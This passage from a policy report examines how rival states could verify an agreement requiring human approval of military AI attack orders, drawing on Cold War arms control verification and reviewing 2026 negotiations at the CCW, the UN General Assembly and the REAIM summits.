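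An SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 carried one, so they gave off neutrons in different patterns. The scientists' detector measured these patterns from outside the canister. Diplomats settled the procedures in a commission that the treaty set up for such questions. The inspectors, who came from a new Pentagon agency under an army general, Roland Lajoie, could tell which missile was inside without opening the canister or learning how its warheads worked. Fujimoto and Benz add that the method caused little disruption to Soviet operations.

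The detector worked because the governments had already decided what to ban and the missiles differed physically in a way that was hard to disguise. The treaty was still vulnerable to other disputes. Inspections ended in 2001 as planned, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty after accusing Russia of deploying a different banned missile.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no system for checking compliance. In 1992, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated it by running a secret biological weapons programme. By then, the convention's members had asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study possible verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint.

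VEREX met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 measures, including declarations, inspections and sampling at suspicious sites. It concluded that no single measure would be enough, but some combinations could increase confidence. Diplomats then spent more than six years negotiating a legally binding protocol. In March 2001 their chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, who had also led VEREX, presented a complete draft.

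The United States rejected it that July. American officials argued that the proposed visits would not catch a determined cheat but would expose the secrets of drug companies and military biodefence programmes. Supporters replied that even imperfect inspections would make cheating riskier. The talks collapsed, and a review conference that December broke up without agreement.

The scientists' task was harder with biological weapons. A laboratory can use the same equipment to make vaccines and weapons, and a small stock of an organism can quickly be grown into a large one. Seismometers can detect a nuclear test from another country, but inspectors have to enter a laboratory to check it, and they may see commercial and military secrets there.

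One weakness of VEREX was that it judged its measures mostly on paper, whereas the seismologists spent years testing theirs in trials with dozens of countries. Some governments held their own trial inspections. More joint trials might have shown companies and defence laboratories how to protect their secrets, but they probably would not have changed the American decision. The American government believed inspections could never detect serious cheating, so it had little reason to accept even a small loss of secrecy.

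### Did experts change what governments wanted?

In *The Emergence of Cooperation* (1992), the political scientist Emanuel Adler gave much of the credit for nuclear arms control to an epistemic community of American strategists and scientists, many of them at the RAND Corporation, Harvard and MIT. Around 1960 they developed the idea that two enemies could make each other safer by limiting certain weapons. If neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate, neither would have a reason to strike first. Missile defences could therefore be dangerous, because they might convince one side that it could survive retaliation.

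Adler explained how this idea spread. The people who developed it first agreed on it among themselves. Several then advised or joined the Kennedy administration, which found the idea useful and adopted parts of it. Scientists and officials carried it to the Soviet Union through Pugwash and formal negotiations. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited missile defences. Adler argued that theory was unusually influential because nobody had experienced a nuclear war between two nuclear powers.

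Soviet policy moved in the direction he described. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Lyndon Johnson that defensive weapons saved lives and were not the cause of the arms race, and five years later his government agreed to limit them. But the Soviet Union may have had other reasons for agreeing, such as the cost of missile defence and the fear that American systems would be better.

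Sceptics think that governments listen to experts when they already want an agreement, and otherwise ignore them or choose experts whose views suit them better. The meetings of 1959 support this view, because the scientists shared a discipline, instruments and data but still divided by nationality. In the talks on biological weapons, too, technical work could not overcome a government's opposition.

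Some events do not fit the sceptical view, however. In 1958, Eisenhower's science advisers gave him a far more favourable view of a test ban than the Pentagon did, and the Geneva report then helped bring his government into the moratorium. American research later led Washington to demand fewer inspections. Experts seem to have had the most influence when leaders were undecided, or agreed on a goal but doubted that they could check compliance. They had much less influence on a government that had made up its mind.

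### What carries over to AI

The Group of Scientific Experts is a good model for when to do the technical work. Its seismologists did theirs before governments agreed on any limit, and researchers could develop tests for military AI equally early. The seismic design waited 16 years for negotiations to begin, and military AI would change too much in that time for the tests to remain useful. But the seismologists kept revising their methods, and an AI group could do the same if its mandate specified the task but not the technique. Fedorov's defence of the 1958 report shows the danger of treating early findings as fixed.

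The group could also practise on earthquakes, which were not part of any country's weapons programme. In AI, the nearest equivalent, besides a shared test of a commercial model, may be an invented accident. American and Chinese specialists could try to explain it from the same records without giving each other access to military systems.

Officers should join negotiations earlier than they did in 1963. By the time the Joint Chiefs set their conditions, diplomats had little choice but to accept them, which led to a large programme of underground tests. If commanders would insist on keeping certain AI systems, negotiators need to know while they can still adjust the rest of the agreement.

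The technical successes would be harder to copy. The neutron detector and the cable each took a physical measurement that settled one question. No such measurement exists for software, which can also change after an inspector leaves. The comparison by Shaw and colleagues suggests that military AI has more in common with biology, so a list of promising measures could fail as the one from VEREX did.

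Both sides would also have to want the agreement. Daley argues that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint, and that a country which expects a lasting lead in AI has little reason to let others monitor it. This objection applies less to a channel for reporting accidents, because even the leading country would want to know that a rival's drone had malfunctioned before deciding whether to fire back.

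## How would the three groups check an agreement together?

Suppose two rival states promise that certain decision-support systems will never issue an attack order until a person has approved it. Each state runs the software in 200 places, including headquarters, ships and command vehicles. No such agreement exists, but an imaginary one can be followed from the first draft to the first accusation. At each step, one group would have to lead and another could stop the work:

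| Step | Who leads | Who could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Define the systems | AI researchers | Officers, if the definition covers defences that cannot wait for a person |
| Declare where they are | Officers | Diplomats, who can hold back their own side's list until the rival's looks complete |
| Decide what inspectors may see | Diplomats | Officers, who have secrets to protect |
| Test compliance | AI researchers | Officers, who control the machines and crews |
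| Handle an ambiguous result | Diplomats | AI researchers, if the two sides' experts read the evidence differently |
| Respond to a breach | Diplomats, on their government's orders | Officers, if the response would leave their forces exposed |

A government can overrule its officers, but it would hesitate to sign an agreement its commanders publicly opposed. Officers could block four of the six steps, more than either of the other groups.

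### Defining and declaring the systems

Researchers should define the systems by what they can do rather than by model, because an army may change models every few months. Shaw and colleagues point out that the threat depends far less on the model than on who uses it, what information it can access and which decisions it may influence. The definition would cover any software that can send a target to a crew or weapon able to attack it. "Approval" would have to mean a named person's decision about a single target. Otherwise, a commander could approve 500 targets with one click.

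Officers would want exceptions for defences such as a ship's automatic gun, which has only seconds to hit an incoming missile. The physicist Jürgen Altmann would exempt such defences from a ban on autonomous weapons (*Verification Is Possible*, 2024). But every exception gives a state a chance to register attack software as defensive.

Officers would then list the installations, and diplomats would exchange the lists on the same day. A rival could use such a list to choose targets. Baker, Kulp and colleagues note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they based their nuclear weapons despite a similar risk.

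A state could cheat by giving false details about a listed system or by leaving a system off the list. Baker and colleagues reason that a cheat will choose whichever method inspectors are least likely to detect, so the arrangement is only about as strong as its weakest check. In this agreement, the weakest check would be the search for unlisted systems.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how well anyone can find hidden computing facilities. Satellites reliably detect those that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 advanced AI chips, but may miss smaller ones. The research group Epoch AI looked for large sites and located facilities holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips, and it traced 15.7 million chips to an owner. Targeting software might need only a few servers in a truck. No satellite could identify those, so inspectors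 would have to rely on informants, intercepted messages and captured equipment.

### What inspectors may see

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that many agreements fail because states refuse to give inspectors full access. States refuse because inspectors would also learn things that could help an attacker. Fear of secret cheating cannot be the whole explanation, they argue, because a state could remove that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere.

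In their model, a state that secretly builds a weapon succeeds in a given period with probability λ. Success exposes the cheating, because the state then uses its new strength to bargain. If it has not yet succeeded, monitoring detects the attempt with probability τ. The total chance of exposure is:

λ + τ(1 − λ)

More monitoring makes cheating less attractive, so a deal needs a minimum level of monitoring. But above some maximum level, the inspecting state learns so much that it would rather attack, or build up its own forces, than keep the deal. If the minimum is higher than the maximum, no level of monitoring works, even when both states would gain from an agreement.

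A promise about human approval may need more monitoring than the model implies. A state that let its software attack unsupervised might tell nobody until a war began. Success would then expose nothing, so detection would depend on τ alone. With λ = 0.2 and τ = 0.5, the chance of exposure would fall from 60% to 50%.

Iraq is the clearest of Coe and Vaynman's cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the palaces that inspectors wanted to search were his homes. On captured tapes, Iraqi officials discussed whether giving in to inspectors would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

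Military AI has secrets of the same kind. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its behaviour. Inspectors with a copy of the weights could test targeting software as often as they liked, but their air force could do the same and might find a paint pattern that makes the software mistake a missile launcher for a lorry. Targeting data are just as sensitive, because a log that proves an officer approved a strike may also reveal which sensor found the target and what else was on the target list.

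Sometimes the evidence needed to check an agreement is also a military secret. For example, researchers would want to know how long an officer has to decide, since approval means little if there is no time to think. But that information would also be useful to a rival planning a surprise attack.

There are several ways to ease the conflict:

- **A neutral inspector** could see everything and tell the other side only whether the state had complied. Coe and Vaynman warn that both governments would have to trust it to report cheating and keep spies out. The United States reportedly infiltrated the UN inspections in Iraq.
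- **Confidential computing** uses security features in a chip to run a test on encrypted material. Both governments first read the test program, one supplies its model, and the chip returns only a pass or a fail. The UK AI Security Institute has tried this in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions, and a government may distrust chips that its rival's companies designed.
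- **Delay** makes some secrets worthless. A list of targets is less useful to an enemy a year after the strikes. This works less well for weights or decision times, which may stay the same for longer.

Observing from outside, as states did with large warships between the world wars, would help little here, because a person's approval leaves almost nothing for an outsider to see.

### Checking approval after the fact

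Even full access to the software would prove little. Altmann observes that its owner could upload another version soon after the inspection. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, adds that autonomy may be just a setting on a weapon that people otherwise control remotely. Altmann and Mark Gubrud, another arms control researcher, therefore proposed in 2013 that inspectors check past attacks. They designed their method for remotely controlled weapons, but it could be adapted to decision-support systems:

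1. Headquarters records what the officer saw and did, the order, and who approved it. The crew's equipment separately records when the order arrived and when the weapon fired.
2. A program turns each record into a hash, a short code that comes out differently if anyone changes even one bit of the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the code.
3. The state keeps the records, and an international body collects the codes.
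4. Months later, the body asks for some of the records, either at random or because it suspects a breach. It computes the codes again and compares them with the originals.

Altmann expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record remote-controlled attacks. But he says the method still needs development, testing and a systematic study of how states might cheat.

Matching codes would prove that nobody had changed a record, but an army could still have staged an approval or left out an attack. Inspectors would therefore need outside evidence to decide which attacks to ask about. Kallenborn suggests looking for reactions too fast for a person, or more drones than the available operators could control. At a headquarters, a similar sign might be 300 attack orders in an hour with two commanders on duty, which leaves 24 seconds of a commander's time for each order. That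 would justify a request for the records, though it would not prove a breach.

The records also cannot show whether an approval was wise. When the US-Israeli strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026, a Tomahawk missile destroyed a primary school in Minab. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran put the death toll at 168, including over 110 children, and cites a Military Times investigation that pointed to a targeting failure, not a malfunction. If an officer approved that target, the strike would have complied with the imaginary agreement.

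### Twenty inspections out of 200

Inspectors could not be everywhere, so they would choose installations at random. Suppose that 10 of the 200 declared installations are in breach and inspectors visit 20. The first visit has a 190/200 chance of finding a compliant installation. If it does, 189 of the remaining 199 are compliant, so the chance for the second visit is 189/199, and so on:

chance of missing all ten breaches = 190/200 × 189/199 × … × 171/181 ≈ 0.34

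The sample therefore has about a 66% chance of including at least one breach. Inspectors would need 51 visits to raise that to 95%. They could instead draw a new sample of 20 every three months, which would give them about a 99% chance over a year if the breaches stayed in place.

A clean result should only partly reassure the other government. If its analysts had thought there was a 50% chance of cheating on this scale, 20 clean visits should lower their estimate to about 25%.

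The calculation also assumes that the test never misses a breach, that all ten breaches are on the list and that nobody changes the software before the inspectors arrive. The chance falls quickly when those assumptions fail:

| Situation | Chance of finding a breach in 20 visits |
|---|---|
| All the assumptions hold | 66% |
| Five of the ten breaches are at undeclared sites | 41% |
| The test detects only half of the breaches that inspectors visit | 40% |
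| Eight of the ten installations restore the approved software in time | 19% |
| All ten breaches are at undeclared sites | 0% |

A state could also install forbidden software the day after a visit, so an inspection reveals only what was installed on the day of the visit. Altmann's records would help, because inspectors could ask about any past date, for which the state would already have handed over the codes. The records would not help with undeclared sites, because the state would hand over no codes for them.

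### Monitoring chips and data centres

Most technical proposals from 2025 and 2026 were designed to check other kinds of agreement, such as a limit on training very large models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, covers how to locate computing power, check that known chips are not being used for a large training run, and confirm that the results of model tests are authentic.

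Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 hardware methods from ready to speculative and found that those a treaty would need most are the least mature. One is a meter inside each chip that counts its calculations. Chip companies might need 18 months to four years to develop it, and it would take another four years to become widespread. Software that recognises AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy when the owner cooperated, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners who disguise their work.

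Two papers show how early some of this work is. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current drawn by an Nvidia H200 chip, including cases in which someone hid training inside other declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for a device that would record the data entering and leaving a group of chips. The paper leaves open how to judge whether the recorded work was allowed.

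| Method | What it could prove | Maturity |
|---|---|---|
| Current sensors | Whether a chip's electricity use fits its declared work | Laboratory measurements |
| Network recorders | What data entered and left a group of chips | Schematic design |
| Meters inside chips | How much calculation a chip has done | No working prototype |
| Confidential computing | That a model passed an agreed test | On sale and piloted, but probably breakable |
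| Secure attack records | That nobody has altered the record of an approval | Existing components, but the full method needs testing |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that a member of staff knows about and reports | Ready to use, with uncertain results |

Baker and colleagues limit their study to projects that use thousands of chips for several months, and acknowledge that small-scale AI may be enough for narrow military uses. Even a perfect meter could not show whether an officer had approved an attack. A network recorder might be more useful where orders leave a headquarters, because inspectors could compare the number of orders with the number of approvals. Officers would probably object to a foreign-designed device at that point in their command system.

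### An ambiguous result, then a breach

If one of the 20 inspections turns up a record that doesn't match its code, someone may have forged the record, or a disk may have failed. If the test wrongly fails 2% of compliant installations, a state that complies everywhere still has a 33% chance of at least one false alarm in 20 inspections. Over a year with four such rounds, the chance rises to about 80%. The two governments should expect false alarms and agree in advance how to handle them.

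Baker and colleagues suggest a series of escalating responses. The inspecting side would first ask for an explanation, ideally through a permanent commission of experts from both countries. It could then investigate the suspicious site more closely, demand more intrusive access, ask for a temporary shutdown or impose a partial penalty.

In the commission, researchers would check other records from the same installation, and officers would explain what the unit was doing that day. The two sides' researchers might still disagree along national lines, as the seismologists did in 1959. They could reduce that risk by using invented cases to agree beforehand which results count as a failure. A shutdown would be harder to arrange. Data centres can pause, but an army would be reluctant to switch off its targeting software during a crisis. Officers might instead agree to have a second person approve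 every order from the suspect installation.

If the breach is real, diplomats have to find out whether the government ordered it or a local commander broke the rules. The government would be easier to believe if it reported the breach before inspectors found it.

If one state breaks the agreement, the other should keep complying, although the usual response is to stop. If it removed human approval too, both would face the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent. Daley suggests penalizing the violation with tougher inspections or the loss of access to the other country's market, both of which would leave the promise in place.

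Daley also cautions that late detection provides information but no warning. Altmann's method has this weakness, because the delay that protects military secrets could also let a state fight a short war before anyone examined its records.

### Daley's warnings about proving an absence

Inspectors would have to rule out every hidden installation, altered program and staged record to be certain that no system ever attacks without approval. Daley concludes, "We will not prove the negative." He was writing about a different hypothetical agreement, in which the United States and China would declare large AI training runs, but his three warnings also apply here.

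He begins with Coe and Vaynman's point that evidence of compliance is mixed with secrets. He then warns that better monitoring can also mean better spying. Even a series of harmless-looking reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A government also has to worry about what future AI systems might infer from data its rival has stored.

Finally, he warns that no instrument can determine how much verification is enough. In the sampling example, 20 visits leave a 34% chance of missing all ten breaches, and 51 visits leave about 5%. Visiting all 200 installations would still miss any undeclared sites. Researchers can calculate how much each extra visit improves the chance of catching a breach, but governments have to choose where to stop. Opponents of an agreement can always describe another way to cheat and call the agreement unverifiable.

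Daley thinks these problems make one another worse. A state that fears spying restricts access, which leaves more doubt about its compliance. Opponents use the doubt to demand more intrusive inspections, and the fear of spying grows. Better technology may not end the cycle, because it also improves spying.

To slow it down, he proposes that inspected states be able to check what inspectors collected, kept and passed on. He also proposes that a panel trusted by both sides test possible methods of cheating, then publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are, but not instructions for cheating. He admits that nobody knows whether letting states check on inspectors would work against a determined state.

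Daley's evidence for the cycle is history and reasoning, not measurements, and the cycle is not inevitable. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The two sides settled for narrower inspections that both considered safe. They knew some cheating might escape detection, but thought the remaining risk acceptable.

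### Should the promise rest on confidence-building alone?

Some experts would give up on verification for now. Altmann reports that a US commission on AI and national security concluded that "arms control of AI-enabled weapon systems is currently technically unverifiable", but also recommended looking for ways to change that. NIPP (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that arms control's usual method of counting and capping weapons does not suit a general-purpose technology like AI. That objection is weaker against a promise about human approval, because such a promise does not cap weapons.

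Weak inspections can do harm, which is a better argument for relying on confidence-building measures such as notifications, visits and demonstrations of approval procedures. A clean result may create false confidence, a false alarm may start a crisis, and the inspection itself may leak secrets. ICRAC (2018), an association of scholars opposed to autonomous weapons, wants strong compliance measures but says that recognising the danger of a robot arms race may matter most.

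But confidence-building alone gives a commander little reason to accept a slower system, because visits and notifications cannot show what the other side will do in a war. Kallenborn thinks checks after the fact might deter the worst violations, though they would not stop them all.

As a compromise, Altmann suggests that states could start keeping secure records voluntarily, with the codes held by an intermediary that both sides trust. After a disputed strike, a government could release its recording, and the intermediary could confirm that nobody had altered it. Both sides would learn whether the method works without having to admit inspectors. If they later wanted a binding agreement, they would already have the codes for earlier attacks.

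This is probably the most that two rivals could do now, since no available method can find a small hidden system and nobody has shown that the records would hold up against a state determined to cheat. In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal needs less monitoring when states have less to gain by cheating. This suggests that the two governments could start with a binding rule on planned attacks against fixed targets, such as bridges and depots, where waiting a few minutes for an officer's decision does little harm. A 66% chance of detection might be enough for those attacks, but it would be much less reassuring for a system that has to respond to a missile in seconds.

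## Do existing forums bring the three groups together?

Rival states would need somewhere to negotiate even a narrow rule on planned attacks. Several forums already cover military AI, and diplomats run most of them. Officers and AI researchers often attend but seldom help make the decisions.

| Forum | Who attends | Who decides | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva | Diplomats and government advisers, usually with campaigners and researchers as observers | 128 states, any of which can block | A mandate to draft an instrument by 2028, which may or may not be binding |
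| UN General Assembly | Diplomats, with invited experts at the June 2026 exchanges | A majority of states, which cannot bind the rest | Three days of informal exchanges in June 2026 |
| Summits on responsible military AI | Ministers, officers, companies and academics | Each state, for itself | A voluntary text that 35 of 85 states endorsed in February 2026 |
| US-led Political Declaration | Officials of the endorsing states | Each state, for itself | 58 endorsements by late 2024 |
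| Unofficial US-China dialogue | Retired officers, former diplomats and academics | Nobody who can commit a government | A glossary and joint proposals |

### The talks on autonomous weapons

The most ambitious talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular weapons, such as landmines and blinding lasers. In 2013 its members decided to hold an informal meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Diplomats have heard technical arguments since that meeting, in May 2014, when the roboticist Ronald Arkin argued that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, and the computer scientist Noel Sharkey argued against him.

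A Group of Governmental Experts later took over the work. Its members are government delegations, not necessarily specialists, and each government decides whether to send an engineer, an officer or only a diplomat. Under the mandate that ended in 2026, the group met for ten days a year and had to adopt its report by consensus, as Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) explains. Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of groups that campaign for a treaty. The chair was Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch disarmament ambassador, whom Le Poidevin (2026) interviewed for Reuters.

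In September 2026 the group agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* described the text as a first step towards treaty talks. It also affirms the need for meaningful human control, according to World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised*. Campaigners complained that the text did too little about weapons designed to strike people, and that the United States, Russia and their allies had weakened it.

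In August, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the guardian of the laws of war, praised an earlier draft in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). It said the draft captured much of the substance of three years of talks and reflected points on which states had converged. This suggests that the group had made progress on content before governments had to decide whether to negotiate a treaty, although the praise does not cover the changes made in September.

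### The Review Conference of November 2026

That decision fell to the Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. The CCW decides by consensus, so any participating state can block a decision. If each of the 128 members were 99% likely to accept a proposal, independently of the others, the chance that all would accept it would be 0.99^128, or about 28%. The real odds would differ because governments influence one another, but a proposal with overwhelming support can still be likely to fail.

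Many governments wanted a treaty. Seven, including Brazil and Ireland, formed a bloc to seek a binding protocol. On 22 October, 50 states called for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The Ireland-led group wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027, up from the ten a year previously allowed, and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting. Midway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, Jurist reports.

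France and Germany had joined the October call, but their support was limited. At the conference, France asked for a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred an "international instrument" to a binding protocol, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Britain, which had not joined the call, resisted binding rules, as did South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel.

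The United States favoured voluntary norms and proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Its approach would largely leave each state to control its own weapons under international humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in war. The Japan Times (2021) reported that the United States, Japan and other countries had already blocked any move towards binding rules at the previous Review Conference, when Joe Biden was president.

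Russia also argued that existing law was enough, but it obstructed the proceedings too. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day in a dispute over observers' rights. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was stalling deliberately, whereas the American delegates were looking for wording that everyone could accept.

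China's position is harder to establish. Bot Mutiny's summary lists it among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or willingness to have one, but China may have risked little by doing so. In 2022 it told the same talks that it would ban only weapons that met several conditions at once, including that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, and few commanders would want such a weapon. China could also expect Russia and the United States to block a treaty without its help.

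### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Magnus Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International and favours a treaty, followed the drafting. His account, Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal shrank:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate", and "instrument or instruments" as an alternative to "protocol".
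3. On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
4. That night, supporters of a treaty gave up the protocol in stages. They accepted an instrument that states would presume to be a protocol, and then one with binding and non-binding elements.
5. At about 2 a.m. the draft proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases.
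6. By 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had disappeared.

Delegates said in the hallways that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to agree to any negotiations. If so, no explanation from an officer or researcher in Geneva that night would have changed Russia's answer.

The Group of Governmental Experts will work on an instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should be binding. Because the group must again proceed by consensus, either the United States or Russia can still block a binding text.

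Officials and campaigners disagreed about how much this achieved. Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni had presided over the conference, called it a significant step forward in a foreign ministry statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called it a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass "half full or half empty", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. One diplomat said that the military powers had imposed many obstacles to a protocol, "but at least it remains a possibility", according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

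The diplomat's verdict seems fair. Stop Killer Robots described the group's previous task as gathering ideas, whereas the group now has to produce an instrument. But a future document might contain no obligation that would change what any army does.

The new mandate does give officers and researchers a role. Thöni said the group should work out which weapons humanitarian law can forbid and which weapons states can only regulate, according to AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Lawyers cannot answer that alone, because they need to know, for example, whether a weapon that works in open desert can still tell a soldier from a farmer in a village, and whether its operator could stop it in time.

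The conference was a poor setting for such questions. Russia kept out observers, including the European Union, and the other delegations continued the meeting informally to get around its veto. Campaigners and independent researchers normally follow CCW meetings as observers, but the decisive drafting took place in private. On the last day, the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of non-member countries.

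Løvold concludes that states which want protection from AI weapons will have to pursue it outside the CCW, as governments did when they negotiated the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. They could move that fast because no opponent would have a veto. But the governments that build the most advanced systems would probably stay away, and the remaining states would have to write the rules without the officers who use those weapons.

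### The General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority vote, so no single state can block a resolution, but its resolutions on disarmament are not binding. In 2024 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a draft resolution on AI in the military domain by 165 votes to 2 (North Korea and Russia), with 6 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The draft became resolution 79/239, which encouraged states to work on the opportunities of military AI and its dangers, including arms races, miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict.

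A year later the Assembly adopted a follow-up, resolution 80/58, by 167 votes to 5, according to the United Nations. The United States, which had voted for the similar resolution in 2024, voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The American delegation objected that the text risked leading to "global governance", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The resolution did not limit any weapon, and its main practical result was a three-day meeting.

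At the same session the Assembly also demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems. That resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain and France voted against it, but China did not. The American, British and French governments have all said that people must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. They could hold that position and still reject the resolution, because it covered whole communications systems, parts of which are automated, and linked the demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons. The vote suggests that a principle all three governments accept becomes controversial once someone applies it to particular equipment.

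The UN General Assembly addresses autonomous weapons in separate resolutions. Its First Committee passed the 2025 one by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Stop Killer Robots complained that the resolution only encouraged "further exchanges" without specifying their form.

### Three days in June

The meeting that resolution 80/58 required took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. It was the first UN meeting on military AI as a whole, including decision-support systems, which the talks on autonomous weapons largely leave out. The United States did not attend.

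The organisers knew that the professions misunderstand one another. The agenda in the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) included a session on words that technical, military, legal and policy specialists interpret differently. One question was whether the technical and policy communities understand basic concepts in the same way. Other sessions covered how states test military AI, what operators do and how operators can override a system. Officers and researchers would have to answer most of those questions together.

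The format made this difficult. Delegations had three minutes each for general remarks on the first morning. One of the 18 hours on the agenda went to initiatives from outside national governments. Scientists, companies and campaigners shared that hour with UN bodies, regional organisations and the ICRC, and spoke from the floor without introductory speakers. Klare reports that academic experts also gave presentations during the meeting, so they were not limited to that hour. The agenda reserved no session for military officers, who could speak only if their governments had brought them or the organisers had invited them.

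Participants discussed measures including a binding ban on AI in targeting, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and information exchanges. They reached no consensus on these measures but largely agreed that more consultations would be useful. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, proposed that states spend the following months considering what the Assembly might do next.

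The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs had to give the First Committee a "written factual summary" of the June meeting for the committee's autumn 2026 session. Such a summary can record that some speakers wanted better tests and others wanted a ban. But nobody at the meeting had the task of designing a test, so the summary cannot contain one that officers and researchers have agreed on for diplomats to use.

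### Summits, a commission and a declaration

In February 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea invited a wider range of participants to the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. The ICRC saw the summit as one sign of interest in political action. Ministers and officers met people from companies and universities, so all three groups were present. But governments negotiated the closing text, and everyone else contributed mostly through panels and side events.

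Support from the most powerful states has declined. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed the text in The Hague. A similar number endorsed a more detailed one in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 states attending had endorsed a set of 20 principles by the close, but the United States and China had not.

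The A Coruña principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and call for clear chains of command, risk assessments, thorough testing and training for operators. Little in them contradicts the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. They also allow states to withhold information about their oversight arrangements for reasons of national security. The growing detail of the texts may have discouraged some governments, even though the principles are not binding.

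The summits also led to a Global Commission, which the Dutch government launched in 2023 under Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister. The Commission drew on people with diplomatic, military, legal and technical backgrounds, and published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025. It came closer than the summits did to getting the professions to write something together. Because its members did not speak for governments, they could agree on advice, but no government had to follow it.

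The United States launched its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the summit in The Hague. States that endorse it promise, among other things, to review new systems for compliance with the law, test them throughout their life cycles and be able to switch off any that behave in unintended ways. Armed forces have to carry out these technical promises, and officials from endorsing states met in Maryland in March 2024 to discuss how.

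The first version of the declaration also called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the revised version of November 2023 left this out. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. Its present status is unclear. Endorsements do not expire, but someone has to organise meetings and compare practices, and a government that votes against a three-day exchange at the UN is unlikely to do so.

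### Unofficial talks between Americans and Chinese

Experts speak for themselves in unofficial dialogue, called Track 2, and officials join them in mixed dialogue, called Track 1.5. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy in Beijing have held unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019. Early participants included John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister.

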